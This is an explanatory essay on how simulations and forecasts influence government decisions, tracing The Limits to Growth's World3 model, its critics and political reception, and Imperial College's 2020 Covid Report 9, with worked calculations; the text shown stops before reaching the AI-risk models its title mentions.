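# How simulations, scenarios and forecasts persuade governments, from The Limits to Growth to AI risk models

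## What a policy model is and how it can persuade

A policy model is a simulation, scenario or calculation made or used to inform a public decision. Finance ministries model growth and tax receipts, health agencies model the spread of disease, and environmental regulators model how much of a pollutant will reach a river. Famous examples include the computer simulation behind *The Limits to Growth*, a 1972 book on population and resources; the epidemic projections that Imperial College London published in March 2020, a week before Britain locked down; and the emissions scenarios that climate scientists use. More recently, people who worry about advanced AI have presented governments with models too, including stories, with dates, of how AI might develop, and estimates of how long a rule would delay it and how likely it is to end in catastrophe.

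### One model and what people make of it

Suppose a town's landfill site has room for a million tonnes of rubbish, and the town will send 50,000 tonnes there in 2027. A council engineer assumes that the yearly amount changes by a fixed percentage and works out when the site will be full. Her model is a single formula. If *g* is the yearly growth rate, the site lasts ln(1 + 20*g*) / ln(1 + *g*) years, where 20 is the room in the site divided by the first year's waste. The growth rate is a parameter, a number the modeller supplies. At 3%, the site lasts 15.9 years and fills up late in 2042.

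That result is a projection, meaning what the model gives if the stated assumptions hold. The engineer has not claimed that waste will grow by 3%, or that the council will do nothing for sixteen years. A forecast claims that something will happen, ideally with a probability, such as a 60% chance that the site will be full before 2045. To make that forecast, she would have to judge how likely each growth rate is and whether the council will open a recycling plant, and she can't get either judgment from the arithmetic. A scenario is an internally consistent account of a possible future, with or without a probability. In one scenario, the plant opens in 2031 and waste falls every year after that.

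She can also change the growth rate and see how much the answer moves, which modellers call sensitivity analysis:

| Yearly change in waste | Years until full | Date |
|---|---|---|
| +5% | 14.2 | early 2041 |
| +3% | 15.9 | late 2042 |
| none | 20 | end of 2046 |
| −2% | 25.3 | spring 2052 |

The engineer writes in her report that the site will fill up in 2042 if waste grows by 3% a year and the council changes nothing, and she includes the table. The official who writes a one-page summary for the councillors has no room for the table and puts "on current trends, the site will be full in 2042". The local paper runs the headline "Town to run out of room for rubbish by 2042". The summary left out the range and shortened the condition to "on current trends", which most readers take as a description of the world rather than an assumption. The headline left out the condition entirely, so a conditional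 result became a prediction.

The slip also distorts how people judge the model later. Suppose the headline alarms the council into opening the recycling plant, and the site still has room in 2050. Somebody will say that the model was wrong. The headline was wrong, but the engineer's projection depended on a condition that never came true, so the outcome doesn't show whether the projection was right.

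*Computational Modelling of Public Policy* (Gilbert, Ahrweiler and colleagues, 2018), a paper by researchers who build such models, argues that predicting a particular value at a particular date is rarely possible in social policy. Outcomes depend on chance, past history and feedback, as well as events outside the model. The researchers find models more useful for exploring several futures without committing to any of them, and more useful still for showing that an outcome is impossible under the given assumptions. The landfill model, for example, shows that the site cannot last beyond 2046 unless waste falls, whether or not one accepts the 3%.

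### Where the authority comes from

In *Trust in Numbers* (1995), the historian Theodore Porter gave the best-known account of why officials like numbers. He argued that much of the pressure to quantify came from politics, because unelected officials need to show that their decisions aren't arbitrary, and calculating by fixed rules lets them do that. The usual explanation is that administrators copied quantification from the natural sciences, where it had worked so well. Porter wrote that "Quantification is a way of making decisions without seeming to decide". *Testing bibliometric indicators by their prediction of scientists promotions* (2008) quotes this line to explain the move towards numerical measures of research.

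Porter (1996), in *Statistics, Social Science, and the Culture of Objectivity*, calls quantification "a technology of distance". It suits audiences who do not know the person doing the sums and would not take her word. He compares it to income tax. Nobody thinks the tax code finds each citizen's fair share, but the alternatives are to trust taxpayers to be generous or to let tax officials use their discretion, and people accept neither. An expert who works by such rules has influence only as long as others believe she adds nothing of her own, which Porter describes as power "grounded in a presumption of impotence".

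His main case is the US Army Corps of Engineers, which builds dams and waterways. A 1936 law required the Corps to find that a flood-control project's benefits exceeded its costs before construction could go ahead. On the Kings River in California, the Corps and a rival agency, the Bureau of Reclamation, both wanted to build the same dam. A presidential directive made the choice between them depend on the balance of benefits between irrigation and flood control, but the agencies counted benefits differently and reached contradictory answers. A number can settle a dispute when there is only one, but here there were two, and the dispute became political again. Congress backed the Corps, President Roosevelt backed the Bureau, and the fight went on for more than a decade.

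Models have another advantage over plain statistics because outsiders can rarely see inside them. In *Misunderstanding Models in Environmental and Public Health Regulation*, Wagner, Fisher and Pascual (2010) describe how someone modelling a river must judge whether oxygen, flow or depth drives the system, where and how often to measure, and which equation to draw from the measurements. Policymakers can't see these judgements in the model's output. Wagner, Fisher and Pascual write that modellers do this work "behind the curtain" and that others look closely only when something has gone badly wrong. Two specialists, Peter Preuss and Paul White, wrote in 1985 that the statistics in federal risk assessment could be so complicated that even the assessors did not fully understand them. Appearance may also matter, since a grant abstract on Grantome cites research suggesting that lay users tend to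 trust a simulation's predictions when its output looks realistic.

Numbers can also stand in for a judgement that people would otherwise have to argue about. In *Governing by Numbers*, the sociologist Nikolas Rose points to the formulas governments use to share out grants and set pensions. These formulas are supposed to take the politics out of such decisions by making them automatic and technical, although someone had to choose the formula. In the landfill town, the choice between taxing rubbish, burning it and sending it to a poorer neighbour is a choice about who should bear the cost. A councillor who says the model shows the need for an incinerator makes that choice without discussing it. *Models and numbers* (2021) does not oppose using numbers in politics, but asks who should put them back into their context of uncertainty and disputed values, and warns that the job could turn scientists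 into "shadow politicians".

### Answer machines and rhetorical devices

Wagner, a law professor at the University of Texas, and her co-authors argue that US regulators, legislators and judges treat models as "answer machines", a phrase from John Leslie King and Kenneth Kraemer of the University of California. The habit begins in the statutes. Under the Clean Water Act, modellers are expected to find the exact point at which cuts in pollution will bring a river up to standard, and officials then divide up the cuts. Under the Clean Air Act, a state must use models to show that its air will meet national limits by a deadline, or it can lose federal highway money. In health risk assessments, the Environmental Protection Agency (EPA) habitually gave single figures without error bars. The National Research Council, which advises the federal government on science, objected in 1994 that this "suppresses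 information about sources of error".

When Wagner analysed court reviews of EPA models, she found that near-complete deference was by far the most common response from judges. People also make the opposite mistake of rejecting a whole model because it contains guesses and uncertainty. Wagner and colleagues trace both reactions to the expectation that a model either delivers the truth or is worthless.

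The paper's evidence consists largely of statutes, court opinions and the criticisms of expert committees. It shows what the American system requires of models better than it shows what officials privately believe, since a regulator who publishes a single figure may know that it is unreliable. She may also have little choice, because a legal limit has to be one number. Roy Albert, an EPA scientist whom the paper cites, held that the scientist's job was to "take a position", since refusing one position means taking another. The misunderstanding is not universal, and the paper credits the EPA with running several models side by side to gauge the uncertainty about mercury in fish.

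Thorngate and Tavakoli (2009), in *Simulation, Rhetoric, and Policy Making*, look at the people who present simulations. They observe that many simulations exist because someone hopes to change what policymakers believe, and that a simulation with that purpose becomes "a rhetorical device, a tool of social influence". They do not mean this as a complaint. The two Canadian researchers review what modern rhetoric teaches about changing attitudes and show how modellers could use it to gain more influence. They are franker about this than most people who write about modelling. But a technique that makes a good simulation more persuasive will presumably do the same for a bad one.

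### What models do for an argument

There is also a serious case that models discipline argument by forcing people to write down their assumptions. If the engineer had simply told the council that the landfill was filling up fast, an opponent could have done little but disagree. Because she wrote "3%", he can point out that waste grew by only 1% a year over the last decade, rerun the sum and get a different date. Gilbert and colleagues say that the main benefit of a policy model is often the understanding people gain from building and using it, and that the numbers matter less. Hodges (1991), then at the RAND research institute, goes further in *Six (or So) Things You Can Do with a Bad Model*. Hodges accepts that nobody can properly check many policy models against reality, combat models above all, but argues that people can still make good use of them. Wagner and her co-authors partly support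 this case too, writing that without models regulators would have only data and theories with little to connect them.

Porter's history supports the point. Electricity companies and railways that disliked the Corps's dams and canals sent representatives to congressional hearings, where they made the engineers explain their sampling, traffic estimates and interest rates. The companies rarely won, but the Corps had to spell out its methods in detail mainly because of such challenges. Jerome Ravetz, who reviewed *Trust in Numbers* for *Issues in Science and Technology* in 1997, saw something similar in environmental risk assessment, which he thought was stronger for openly admitting that values and assumptions affect its results.

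The companies, though, had a motive, money and a hearing where they could argue their case. Written assumptions constrain an argument only if an outsider can obtain them and has the skill and time to challenge them. Most policy models never face such a critic. Gilbert and colleagues concede that models can look like black boxes whose outputs depend on assumptions that are hard to validate. Codes of practice for modellers, such as the British government's Aqua Book, are meant to compensate for some of this missing scrutiny.

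### What governments do with research

Since the 1970s, scholars have studied how governments use research, including models. They usually distinguish three uses. In instrumental use, the findings directly inform a decision, as when a council reads a landfill report and votes for a recycling plant. In conceptual use, the findings change how people see a problem, so that councillors who thought of rubbish as a matter of collection rounds begin to think of it as a matter of space. In symbolic use, the findings justify a decision already made for other reasons, as when the council chooses the plant, perhaps to win a grant, and then cites the report.

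Writers often credit the distinction between instrumental, conceptual and symbolic use to Carol Weiss, a Harvard scholar who spent decades on the subject. Alkin and King (2016), in *The Historical Development of Evaluation Use*, credit several people. Robert Rich separated instrumental from conceptual use, Karin Knorr added symbolic use, and Weiss developed the idea of conceptual use under the name "enlightenment". Knorr's category also covered officials who announce a study in order to delay acting. The researcher Donald Pelz pointed out in 1978 that the boundaries between the categories are blurred. An official who finds that a report confirms her own judgement is using it conceptually, and if she then shows it to a legislative committee to win its support, she is also using it symbolically.

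Weiss thought instrumental use was rare. Her 1979 paper, summarised in AcaWiki's *The Many Meanings of Research Utilization*, says it requires a well-defined decision, people with the authority to take it, an issue that depends at least partly on information, and clear findings that arrive in time and do not offend strong political interests. In a 1987 address, *Evaluation for Decisions*, she told professional evaluators that things usually go on much as they would have without the study. Decisions come out of bargaining among many people, and no study answers all their questions. But ideas from research do slowly reach people and change the terms in which they argue. Politicians, though, "most commonly use research to support an existing position", according to MIT OpenCourseWare's *Evaluation's Impact*, the notes of a class that Weiss visited.

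### Testing for influence

A model influenced a decision if the decision would have been different without it. Nobody can directly observe what would have happened without the model, but three questions can help us judge.

A model that arrived after a decision can only have served to justify it. The model's relevant date is when the decision-makers first saw its results, often in draft and well before publication. The decision may also have been made before it was announced.

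When officials say that a model influenced their decision, their word is evidence, but they have reasons to exaggerate. Weiss noted that citing studies lets officials show colleagues and the public that they are good decision-makers. Meeting minutes or an email from the time are stronger evidence than a later speech, and an admission that embarrasses the speaker is stronger evidence than a boast.

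The counterfactual, what would probably have happened without the model, is the hardest of the three to establish. Landry, in *Climbing the Ladder*, defines instrumental use as research that leads to decisions "that would not have been made otherwise". The best clues are what similar governments did without the model, which plans were already under way, and whether other evidence supported the same decision. The engineer's report probably had less influence than its author thinks if the next town opened a recycling plant the same year without one.

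Conceptual influence is harder to pin down because it can't be traced to a single vote. One of Weiss's studies shows this with DARE, a drug-education programme run by most American school districts. Uniformed police officers taught schoolchildren to refuse drugs, but randomised trials found that children who had taken the programme were no less likely to use drugs as teenagers. Districts kept running it at first. When Weiss and her colleagues interviewed officials in four states some eight years after the first results, many districts had cut the programme back or dropped it. Weiss attributed this partly to teenage drug use no longer being the public crisis it had been in the early 1980s, so the trials alone don't explain the change.

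## The Limits to Growth, 1972

In 1972 a team at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT) published *The Limits to Growth*, a book about a computer model in which population and industry grow inside fixed limits. When the team ran the model forward to 2100, growth ended in collapse. The book sold millions of copies in some thirty languages. Economists attacked it within days, and researchers were still checking its curves against data fifty years later.

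### From World2 to World3

The idea for the study came from the Club of Rome, an informal association of scientists, businessmen and officials that grew out of a meeting in Rome in April 1968. Aurelio Peccei, an Italian industrial manager with ties to Fiat and Olivetti, founded the club. Members believed that poverty, pollution, inflation and urban sprawl made one another worse, and that governments failed because they treated each separately.

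In June 1970 the Club met in Bern, where Hasan Ozbekhan, a Turkish economist, proposed a model of the world's interconnected problems. According to a Club of Rome history, the members thought it would take too long and cost too much, and Jay Forrester of MIT offered them another. Forrester had designed air-defence systems in the 1940s and 1950s, then developed system dynamics, a way of simulating a factory or a city as a set of quantities that change one another over time. *Limits to Growth Revisited* (Hecox, 1976) reports that Forrester had a rough world model, World1, ready in early July, that members of the Club spent ten days at MIT later that month, and that their executive committee then set up a one-year, $250,000 research programme funded by the Volkswagen Foundation.

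Forrester turned World1 into World2, which tracks population, natural resources, industrial capital, agricultural capital and pollution, and published it in *World Dynamics* in 1971. His colleague Dennis Meadows ran the funded project, in which a team of seventeen divided World2 into more detailed sectors to make World3, which has about 150 equations. A newspaper reported in July 1971 that the team's revisions had not made "any major differences to the crisis forecasts". This was weak support for the forecasts, because World3 kept World2's basic structure and was likely to agree with it.

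### The reserve formula

Before they reach the computer model, Meadows, Meadows and colleagues (1972), in *The Limits to Growth*, do a calculation that anyone can repeat. Divide the known reserves of a mineral by one year's use and the answer, *s*, is the number of years the reserves would last if use stayed constant. But people were using more of nearly every mineral each year. If use grows at a rate *r*, then after *t* years it is e^(*rt*) times what it is now, and by year *T* people have used (e^(*rT*) − 1)/*r* times the present year's amount. The reserves run out when that total reaches *s*, which gives

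*T* = ln(*rs* + 1) / *r*

This is the landfill formula again, except that growth compounds continuously instead of once a year.

The book's main example is chromium. Known reserves were about 775 million tonnes and mines produced 1.85 million tonnes a year, so *s* was about 420 years. With use growing by 2.6% a year, the formula gives ln(0.026 × 420 + 1) / 0.026, or about 95 years. If new discoveries multiplied the reserves by five, *s* would be 2,100 years and the chromium would last 154 years, only 59 years longer. Another fivefold increase would add about 61 more, because reserves enter the formula through a logarithm.

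| Resource | Years at constant use | Years at growing use | Years at growing use, with five times the reserves |
|---|---|---|---|
| Chromium | 420 | 95 | 154 |
| Copper | 36 | 21 | 48 |
| Petroleum | 31 | 20 | 50 |
| Gold | 11 | 9 | 29 |

Many readers took these numbers as forecasts that the world would run out of gold around 1980 and oil around 1990. Meadows and colleagues had encouraged this mistake by calling the result the "probable lifetime" of each resource, though only on the condition that use kept growing. They also warned that the real answer depended on ore quality, mining costs and substitutes. A separate chromium model that included these factors gave a lifetime of 125 years, or 145 with doubled reserves. The larger problem is that "known reserves" means what companies have already found and can mine at a profit. Companies look for more as they use up what they have, so the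 figure is a poor measure of how much is in the ground.

World3 represents all minerals and fuels as a single resource, with a 250-year supply at 1970 rates of use, instead of using this table.

### How World3 works

World3 is made of stocks and flows. A stock is a quantity at a given moment, such as the number of people or factories. A flow is the rate at which something adds to or subtracts from a stock. Births add to the population and deaths reduce it, while investment adds to industrial capital and wear reduces it. The resource stock has no inflow, so it can only fall.

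The flows depend on the stocks, which creates feedback loops. In a positive loop, a change causes more of the same change. More people have more children, and more factories make more machines for building factories. Negative loops counteract change. More people means less food each, which raises the death rate and slows population growth. The team drew about a hundred such links. They had decent data for some and almost none for others. One link reduces life expectancy as pollution rises, and they admitted guessing that ten times the pollution of 1970 would do almost nothing and a hundred times would do great harm. They tried several shapes for this link, found that the model's general behaviour hardly changed, and kept the one they thought most plausible.

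Delays matter as much as the loops. Children take about fifteen years to reach childbearing age, so a population with many children keeps growing long after couples start having fewer. In a separate simulation of the pesticide DDT, the team assumed that farmers cut their use steadily from 1970 and stopped in 2000. The amount in fish still rose for more than ten years and didn't return to its 1970 level until 1995. Meadows and colleagues compare this to driving a car. The car always responds some time after the driver sees a bend, which is harmless at low speed but disastrous if the driver keeps accelerating.

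The team's main result, the "standard run", assumes no great change in how people live or what they value. It starts in 1900 and follows history fairly well until 1970, when population reaches 3.5 billion and about 95% of the resources remain. Output then keeps growing, and the resource stock falls quickly. Poorer ores need more machinery, so mining takes a rising share of the world's capital.

An example with invented numbers shows why an economy shrinks when mining takes too much of its capital. Suppose an economy has 100 units of capital, of which 7 wear out each year, and each unit not used in mining lets it build 0.1 units of new capital a year. When mining takes 5% of the capital, the economy builds 9.5 units a year and grows. At 30% it builds 7 and stands still. At 50% it builds 5 and shrinks, while the ore keeps getting worse. In World3, industry shrinks in the same way, and farming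 declines with it because farms depend on fertiliser, pesticides and fuel. Population keeps rising for some years because of delays in the model, until lack of food and medical care pushes up the death rate. *The Limits to Growth* calls this pattern "overshoot and collapse".

They then tried to rescue the model with technology, adding one improvement after another.

| Assumption | What ends growth |
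|---|---|
| Standard run | Resources run short |
| Twice the resources | Pollution |
| Twice the resources, and recycling that cuts the need for new ones to a quarter | Pollution |
| The same, with pollution per unit of output cut to a quarter | Shortage of farmland and food |
| The same, with crop yields doubled | Pollution |
| The same, with perfect birth control instead of doubled yields | Food, about 20 years later |
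| All of these together | Eroded land, scarce resources and pollution at once, before 2100 |

The model produced a stable world only in runs that also held population and capital constant. *The Limits to Growth* concluded from this that people should choose to stop growth, and that the sooner they began, the better their chances.

The team insisted that the standard run was not a forecast. They left the vertical scales off their graphs, wrote that "none of these computer outputs is a prediction", and said the curves were not valid after the point where collapse began. In the terms used here, each run is a projection. But an earlier chapter says that without major change growth "will certainly stop within the next century, at the latest". The book's opening pages also call a sudden decline the "most probable result" of present trends, so readers who took the standard run as a forecast misread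 it only slightly.

### The launch and the computer

*World Dynamics*, published in 1971 with all its equations, got little attention outside the scientific journals. Hecox notes that *The Limits to Growth* had essentially the same structure and conclusions. Potomac Associates, a new Washington research firm, acquired the rights. It hired an editor and an illustrator to rework a draft by Donella Meadows, Dennis's wife and a member of the team, and then hired a public relations firm to promote the book. Newspapers across the country carried the story on 27 February 1972. The book was launched on 2 March at the Smithsonian Institution in Washington, at an event paid for by the Xerox Corporation and attended by 250 invited guests and a crowd of reporters. Four days later *The Guardian* printed extracts, which Tucker (1972), in *Predicament of Man*, introduced as one of the very rare documents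 "that may change the course of mankind".

The Limits to Growth did not include its model's equations. Meadows and colleagues wrote that a formal model had a great advantage over the vague models in people's heads, because every assumption was "open to inspection and criticism by all". But they did not publish the technical report containing the assumptions until more than two and a half years after the book. While the book was becoming famous, almost nobody could check them except the team and a few groups of critics who had seen drafts.

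The *New York Times* headline *Doomsday, Says MIT Computer, May Be Just 100 Years Away* (Reinhold, 1972) attributed the forecast to a computer rather than to a team of people with opinions about birth rates. Critics told Reinhold that the equations for pollution's effects rested largely on opinion. Dennis Meadows replied that the numbers were good because the model fitted the trends from 1900 to 1970. In *Computation and the Human Predicament*, published in *American Scientist*, the journalist Brian Hayes recalls that he was fascinated in 1972 but could not explore the model himself. Twenty years later he could run it on a desktop computer and change its settings.

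A computer traces the consequences of assumptions without error, as Meadows and colleagues said, but it does so for bad assumptions too. Reviewing *The Limits to Growth* for *The New York Times*, Passell, Roberts and Ross (1972) thought the computer model gave arbitrary conclusions "the ring of science", and they summed up the book with the programmers' maxim "Garbage In, Garbage Out". They added that Thomas Malthus, the English economist who argued around 1800 that population would outrun food, had made the book's point without a computer.

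### Critics and replies

Passell and colleagues had two serious complaints. The first was that World3 has no prices. When copper becomes scarce in the real world, its price rises, and manufacturers use less of it, switch to aluminium or plastic, and pay people to look for more. In World3, scarcity only makes mining more expensive. The second was that population and industry grow exponentially in the model, while technology improves in single jumps, such as one doubling of crop yields. Exponential growth will always overtake a single jump, so the reviewers thought the team had rigged the result. They also noticed that in one of the World2 runs crowding slows population growth and the world avoids collapse, and that The Limits to Growth left this run out.

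Critics fairly object that World3 leaves out prices, but the model also makes substitution easier than it really is. It combines all minerals and fuels into one stock, so industry can replace any of them with any other at no cost.

The best-known academic attack was William Nordhaus's "World Dynamics: Measurement Without Data", published in the *Economic Journal* in 1973. Nordhaus, a young Yale economist who later won a Nobel Prize, aimed it at Forrester's World2, but Bardi, a defender of the MIT study, observes that the criticisms plainly applied to *The Limits to Growth* too. Nordhaus complained that Forrester had made up his equations instead of estimating them from evidence. His clearest example was that World2 made population grow faster as living standards rose, other things being equal, whereas statistics showed that growth slows as countries become rich. He also reported that the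 model's outcome changed when he added technical progress and let capital replace natural resources.

Forrester, Low and Mass (1974), *The debate on World dynamics*, replied that Nordhaus had made an unfair comparison on population. He compared one link from World2, the effect of living standards with everything else held constant, with national statistics in which food supply and much else change along with income. With all the links acting together, they said, World2 agreed with the statistics. This is a good answer on that point, and it shows the risk of testing a model one equation at a time. It doesn't answer the wider complaint, since a model can agree with the statistics overall and still rest on links that nobody has measured.

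Nordhaus did give the MIT researchers some credit. In an interview in the collection *Debate sobre el crecimiento*, he said they had made explicit and quantitative what people had grasped only as an impression. In *On Accuracy, Precision and the Real World*, written for the RAND research institute, Allen (1975) examined two modified versions of the world model and concluded that Forrester and Meadows generally overstated its suitability as a policy tool.

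The most thorough critics worked at the University of Sussex. They had a draft of the technical report, so they could run World3 themselves. In Cole, Freeman and colleagues (1973), *Models of doom*, they found that the results depended heavily on a few assumptions, and that steady technical progress, improving year after year in place of the single jumps, removed the collapse. The reserve formula shows why the form of the assumption matters so much. Take chromium again, with demand for goods that contain it growing at 2.6% a year:

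| Assumption about chromium needed per unit of goods | Years until reserves run out |
|---|---|
| No change | 95 |
| Falls to a quarter, once | 146 |
| Falls by 1% a year | 128 |
| Falls by 2% a year | 210 |
| Falls by 3% a year | Never |

In the last row, use falls by 0.4% a year forever, so total future use equals 250 years' worth at today's rate. The known reserves hold 420 years' worth.

The result undercut a claim the book relied on. Meadows and colleagues had written that even large changes to the input numbers would alter the timing of events but not the general pattern of growth and collapse. Their sensitivity analysis varied the sizes of the jumps but didn't let technology compound. Allen Kneese and Ronald Ridker, of the research institute Resources for the Future, made the same objection to the US Congress in 1973.

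The MIT team's reply, "A Response to Sussex", accused the critics of applying "micro reasoning to macro problems", and of failing to say precisely which advances would allow growth to continue or to offer a model of their own. This was a fair criticism, because steady progress for a century is also an assumption. In the last row of the table above, savings have to outpace demand every year without end, and some savings run into physical or economic limits. The book cites a sugar factory where removing all the organic waste from its water would cost a hundred times as much as removing 30%. The disagreement was therefore about how long technology can keep improving and what it costs, and World3 could not settle that because both were inputs to the model. The Sussex team showed that the collapse followed from a pessimistic guess, but did not show that the optimistic one was correct.

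Latin American researchers objected to the values behind the MIT work. At a Club of Rome meeting in Rio de Janeiro in 1970, they complained that it reflected the worries of rich countries. The Bariloche Foundation in Argentina then built its own world model under the geologist Amílcar Herrera, and published it in English in 1976 as *Catastrophe or New Society?* The team argued that two-thirds of humanity already lived in the catastrophe that the MIT model projected, and that the obstacles to ending it were political and social rather than physical.

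The MIT team had asked where present trends would lead, while Herrera's asked whether the world could feed, house and educate everyone. At each step, Herrera's model therefore divides labour and capital among food, housing, education and other goods so as to raise life expectancy at birth as much as possible, and family size falls as living conditions improve. In its runs, developing countries could meet their people's basic needs shortly after 2000 if production served needs instead of profit. Nobody expected governments to behave that way, so this was no more a forecast than World3's standard run. But the comparison made clear that World3's assumption of "no great change in human values" was a choice rather than a neutral starting point, and that the range of futures a model can produce depends on such choices.

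### Fifty years of data

Several researchers have since compared World3's curves with what happened. In 2008 Graham Turner, a physicist at CSIRO, Australia's national science agency, compared the book's runs with data for 1970 to 2000 and found that the standard run fitted well on almost every measure. In 2020 Gaya Herrington, then at the accounting firm KPMG, compared ten measures with four scenarios from an updated version of World3. In 2023 Arjuna Nebel and colleagues adjusted the model's parameters to fit data up to 2022 and ran it again. The new run still showed overshoot and collapse, but most of the peaks were higher and came a few years later.

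The standard run put the collapse in the twenty-first century, and these studies refute the criticism that the book predicted disaster by 2000 and was therefore wrong. In 1997, before the collapse was due, the Associated Press asked a dozen experts to look back. The Los Angeles Times' *25 Years After 'Limits to Growth,' the Earth Betters the Experts* quotes the agronomist Norman Borlaug as saying that the Club's "dreadful picture" had not come true.

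But the studies can't show much more than that, because nearly every run in the book rises through the 1970s, 1980s and 1990s, as the world economy did. A model with no limits would have risen too, so this growth is poor evidence for the later turn away from growth, which is the controversial part. Two of Herrington's four scenarios fitted the data about equally well, though in one pollution brings collapse and in the other exceptionally fast technical progress lets growth end without a steep fall. Dennis Meadows's defence in 1972, that the model matched the record from 1900 to 1970, had the same weakness.

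The original projections are already off where they can be checked against history. In the 1974 technical report, population peaks at seven billion in 2030, but the actual population passed eight billion in 2022. Nebel's team refitted the model to correct errors like this, so its agreement with the data up to 2022 is partly a result of the fitting. Their work shows that overshoot doesn't depend on the particular numbers of 1972, but it keeps the model's structure, which is what the Sussex group objected to.

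### Mansholt's letter and American politics

Sicco Mansholt, the European commissioner for agriculture, read the MIT team's draft of July 1971 and wrote to the president of the European Commission, Franco Maria Malfatti, on 9 February 1972, three weeks before the launch. Mansholt (1972) proposed that Europe stop pursuing the highest possible gross national product and adopt a central economic plan that national plans would have to respect. He wanted lower value-added tax on goods made by clean methods with recycled materials, heavy taxes on new cars to make people keep old ones, and an end to state help for large families. He expected material living standards to fall.

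The letter does well on timing and quality of evidence in the test of influence described earlier, because Mansholt wrote it after reading the draft and addressed it to a colleague rather than the public. He listed the team's five factors, explaining that he chose them because the report was built on them, and cited the model's runs by number. He was persuaded before anyone had checked the model, writing that "although it is not yet known how exact the calculations are", the general line was clear enough to serve as a basis for discussion.

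World3 changed how Mansholt saw the world, which is conceptual use in the terms of the last section, but there is little sign that the model or his letter changed a decision. He doubted that the Commission could put concrete proposals to ministers in its last year, and thought of the exercise as a "last will and testament". He became president of the Commission that March and left the following January. Europe got no central plan and went on pursuing growth. The Commission had already published its first paper on environmental policy in July 1971, so its later environmental work can't be credited to him or to World3 without further evidence.

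Elliot Richardson, President Nixon's secretary of health, education and welfare, was the most enthusiastic official in Washington. The Club of Rome's *How to change the paradigm* (2023) quotes him calling the study "too thoughtful, too thorough, and the implications too disastrous" to ignore. He argued that the United States already prepared for much less likely disasters, and he commissioned an inquiry. By the time the inquiry was finished, critics had badly damaged the book's reputation and Richardson had resigned over Watergate. Hecox reports that other politicians at the launch expressed concern but endorsed nothing beyond further study.

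Even the concern came only partly from the book. The United States had set up its Environmental Protection Agency in 1970, and in January 1972 a group of 33 British scientists called on their country to halve its population. Nordhaus (1992) attributed the book's eager audience to existing worries about population and pollution, and then to the oil price rises after 1973. President Carter ordered a government study of the same questions in 1977, and *The Global 2000 Report to the President*, published in 1980, reached similar conclusions about scarcity. It's hard to say how much of that was due to the MIT work and how much to fuel shortages.

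The phrase "limits to growth" stayed in American politics longer than the model did. In his second inaugural address, in 1985, Ronald Reagan declared that "there are no limits to growth and human progress" when people are free to follow their dreams. By then few politicians were arguing about resource stocks or the delayed effects of pollution. In a 1978 survey of the controversy, Francis Sandbach had already concluded that the optimists had won and that scientific arguments had played only a small part in their victory.

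## Imperial College's Report 9 and the British lockdown, 2020

On 16 March 2020 a team at Imperial College London estimated that Covid-19 would kill about 510,000 people in Great Britain and 2.2 million in the United States if nobody did anything to stop it. A week later Boris Johnson, the prime minister, ordered the British to stay at home. Both supporters and opponents of the lockdown have attributed the order to the estimate. The modellers had better access to power than the MIT team of 1972. Neil Ferguson, the epidemiologist who led the work, sat on the Scientific Advisory Group for Emergencies (SAGE), which advised ministers, and he could email people in Downing Street.

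### How the simulation worked

*Report 9* (Ferguson, Laydon and colleagues, 2020) adapted a simulation that Ferguson's group had built in the 2000s to plan for an influenza pandemic. World3 treated the population as one quantity, whereas the Imperial model is individual-based. It simulates separate people, assigns each one to a household and a school or workplace, and tracks who infects whom. Census data set the ages and household sizes, and data on class sizes and commuting distances determined where people spent their days.

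The virus spreads when an infectious person meets a susceptible one at home, at school, at work or by chance in the community, where people who live near each other meet more often. About a third of infections happen at home, a third at school or work and a third elsewhere. On average, symptoms appear 5.1 days after infection, and people infect others about 6.5 days after being infected themselves. A few people infect many others, while most infect hardly anyone.

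A model of this kind lets the modeller impose a policy directly. For household quarantine, the team assumed that half of households would comply. In those households, when one member fell ill, everyone would stay home for 14 days, cut their contacts in the community by 75% and double their contacts with one another. For social distancing by everybody, the team cut contacts outside home, school and work by 75% and contacts at work by 25%. They described these assumptions as plausible and mostly pessimistic. They could not have known how the British would respond, because no British government had tried such rules in living memory.

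Three inputs to Report 9's model mattered most. The first was the basic reproduction number, R0, which is the average number of people each case infects when nobody is immune. The team used 2.4, based on the early growth of the epidemic in Wuhan, and tested values from 2.0 to 2.6. The second was the infection fatality ratio, the share of infected people who die. The team estimated it from Chinese cases at 0.9%, with a plausible range of 0.4% to 1.4%, and it rose with age from 0.002% in children under ten to 9.3% in people over eighty. The third was the demand for intensive care. The team assumed that 4.4% of infected people would need hospital care, that 30% of those would need critical care, and that half of the critical-care patients would die. Great Britain could expand its capacity to about 5,000 critical-care beds.

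The 510,000 deaths need hardly any of this machinery. In the simplest textbook epidemic, the share of people who eventually catch the disease, *z*, satisfies

*z* = 1 − e^(−R0 × *z*)

With a reproduction number (R0) of 2.4, the final-size equation gives 88% of the population infected. Report 9's simulation gave 81%, which is lower partly because people keep meeting the same relatives and colleagues. Great Britain had about 65 million people, so with 81% of them infected and a fatality ratio of 0.9%, about 474,000 would die, within a tenth of the report's figure of 510,000. The fatality ratio and the reproduction number were therefore enough to imply close to half a million deaths.

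| Input changed | Deaths in Great Britain if nobody acted |
|---|---|
| R0 of 2.0 | 410,000 |
| Central values | 510,000 |
| R0 of 2.6 | 550,000 |
| Fatality ratio of 0.4% | about 230,000 |
| Fatality ratio of 1.4% | about 790,000 |

The last two rows scale the central figure in proportion. Ferguson and colleagues gave the range for the fatality ratio in a caption but reported the headline figure as a single number.

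Report 9 estimated 510,000 deaths in Britain and 2.2 million in the United States "in the (unlikely) absence of any control measures or spontaneous changes in individual behaviour". The estimates left out the extra deaths that would follow if hospitals ran out of room, so they were probably too low for a truly unchecked epidemic. They were too high as forecasts, because frightened people would have stayed at home whatever their governments did.

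The team stated the condition carefully but wrote "we would predict" in the same sentence as the totals. The government put the paper online that June under its full title, *Impact of non-pharmaceutical interventions (NPIs) to reduce COVID-19 mortality and healthcare demand* (2020), and officials added a note that readers should not interpret the results as a forecast. By then the number had been in the newspapers for three months.

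### Mitigation and suppression

Report 9 mainly compared two strategies. Under mitigation, a government slows the epidemic without stopping it. R, the number of people each case infects at a given moment, stays above 1 until enough people are immune for the epidemic to decline. Under suppression, a government pushes R below 1, so that each generation of cases is smaller than the last. From a starting R of 2.4, this requires preventing more than 1 − 1/2.4, or 58%, of infections.

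| Strategy for Great Britain (R0 of 2.4) | Deaths | Peak demand for critical-care beds |
|---|---|---|
| None | 510,000 | 180,000 |
| Best mitigation: isolate cases, quarantine households, distance the over-70s | about 250,000 | at least eight times capacity |
| Suppression: isolate cases, quarantine households, distance everyone, close schools and universities | 8,700 to 39,000 over two years | 1,200 to 4,900 |

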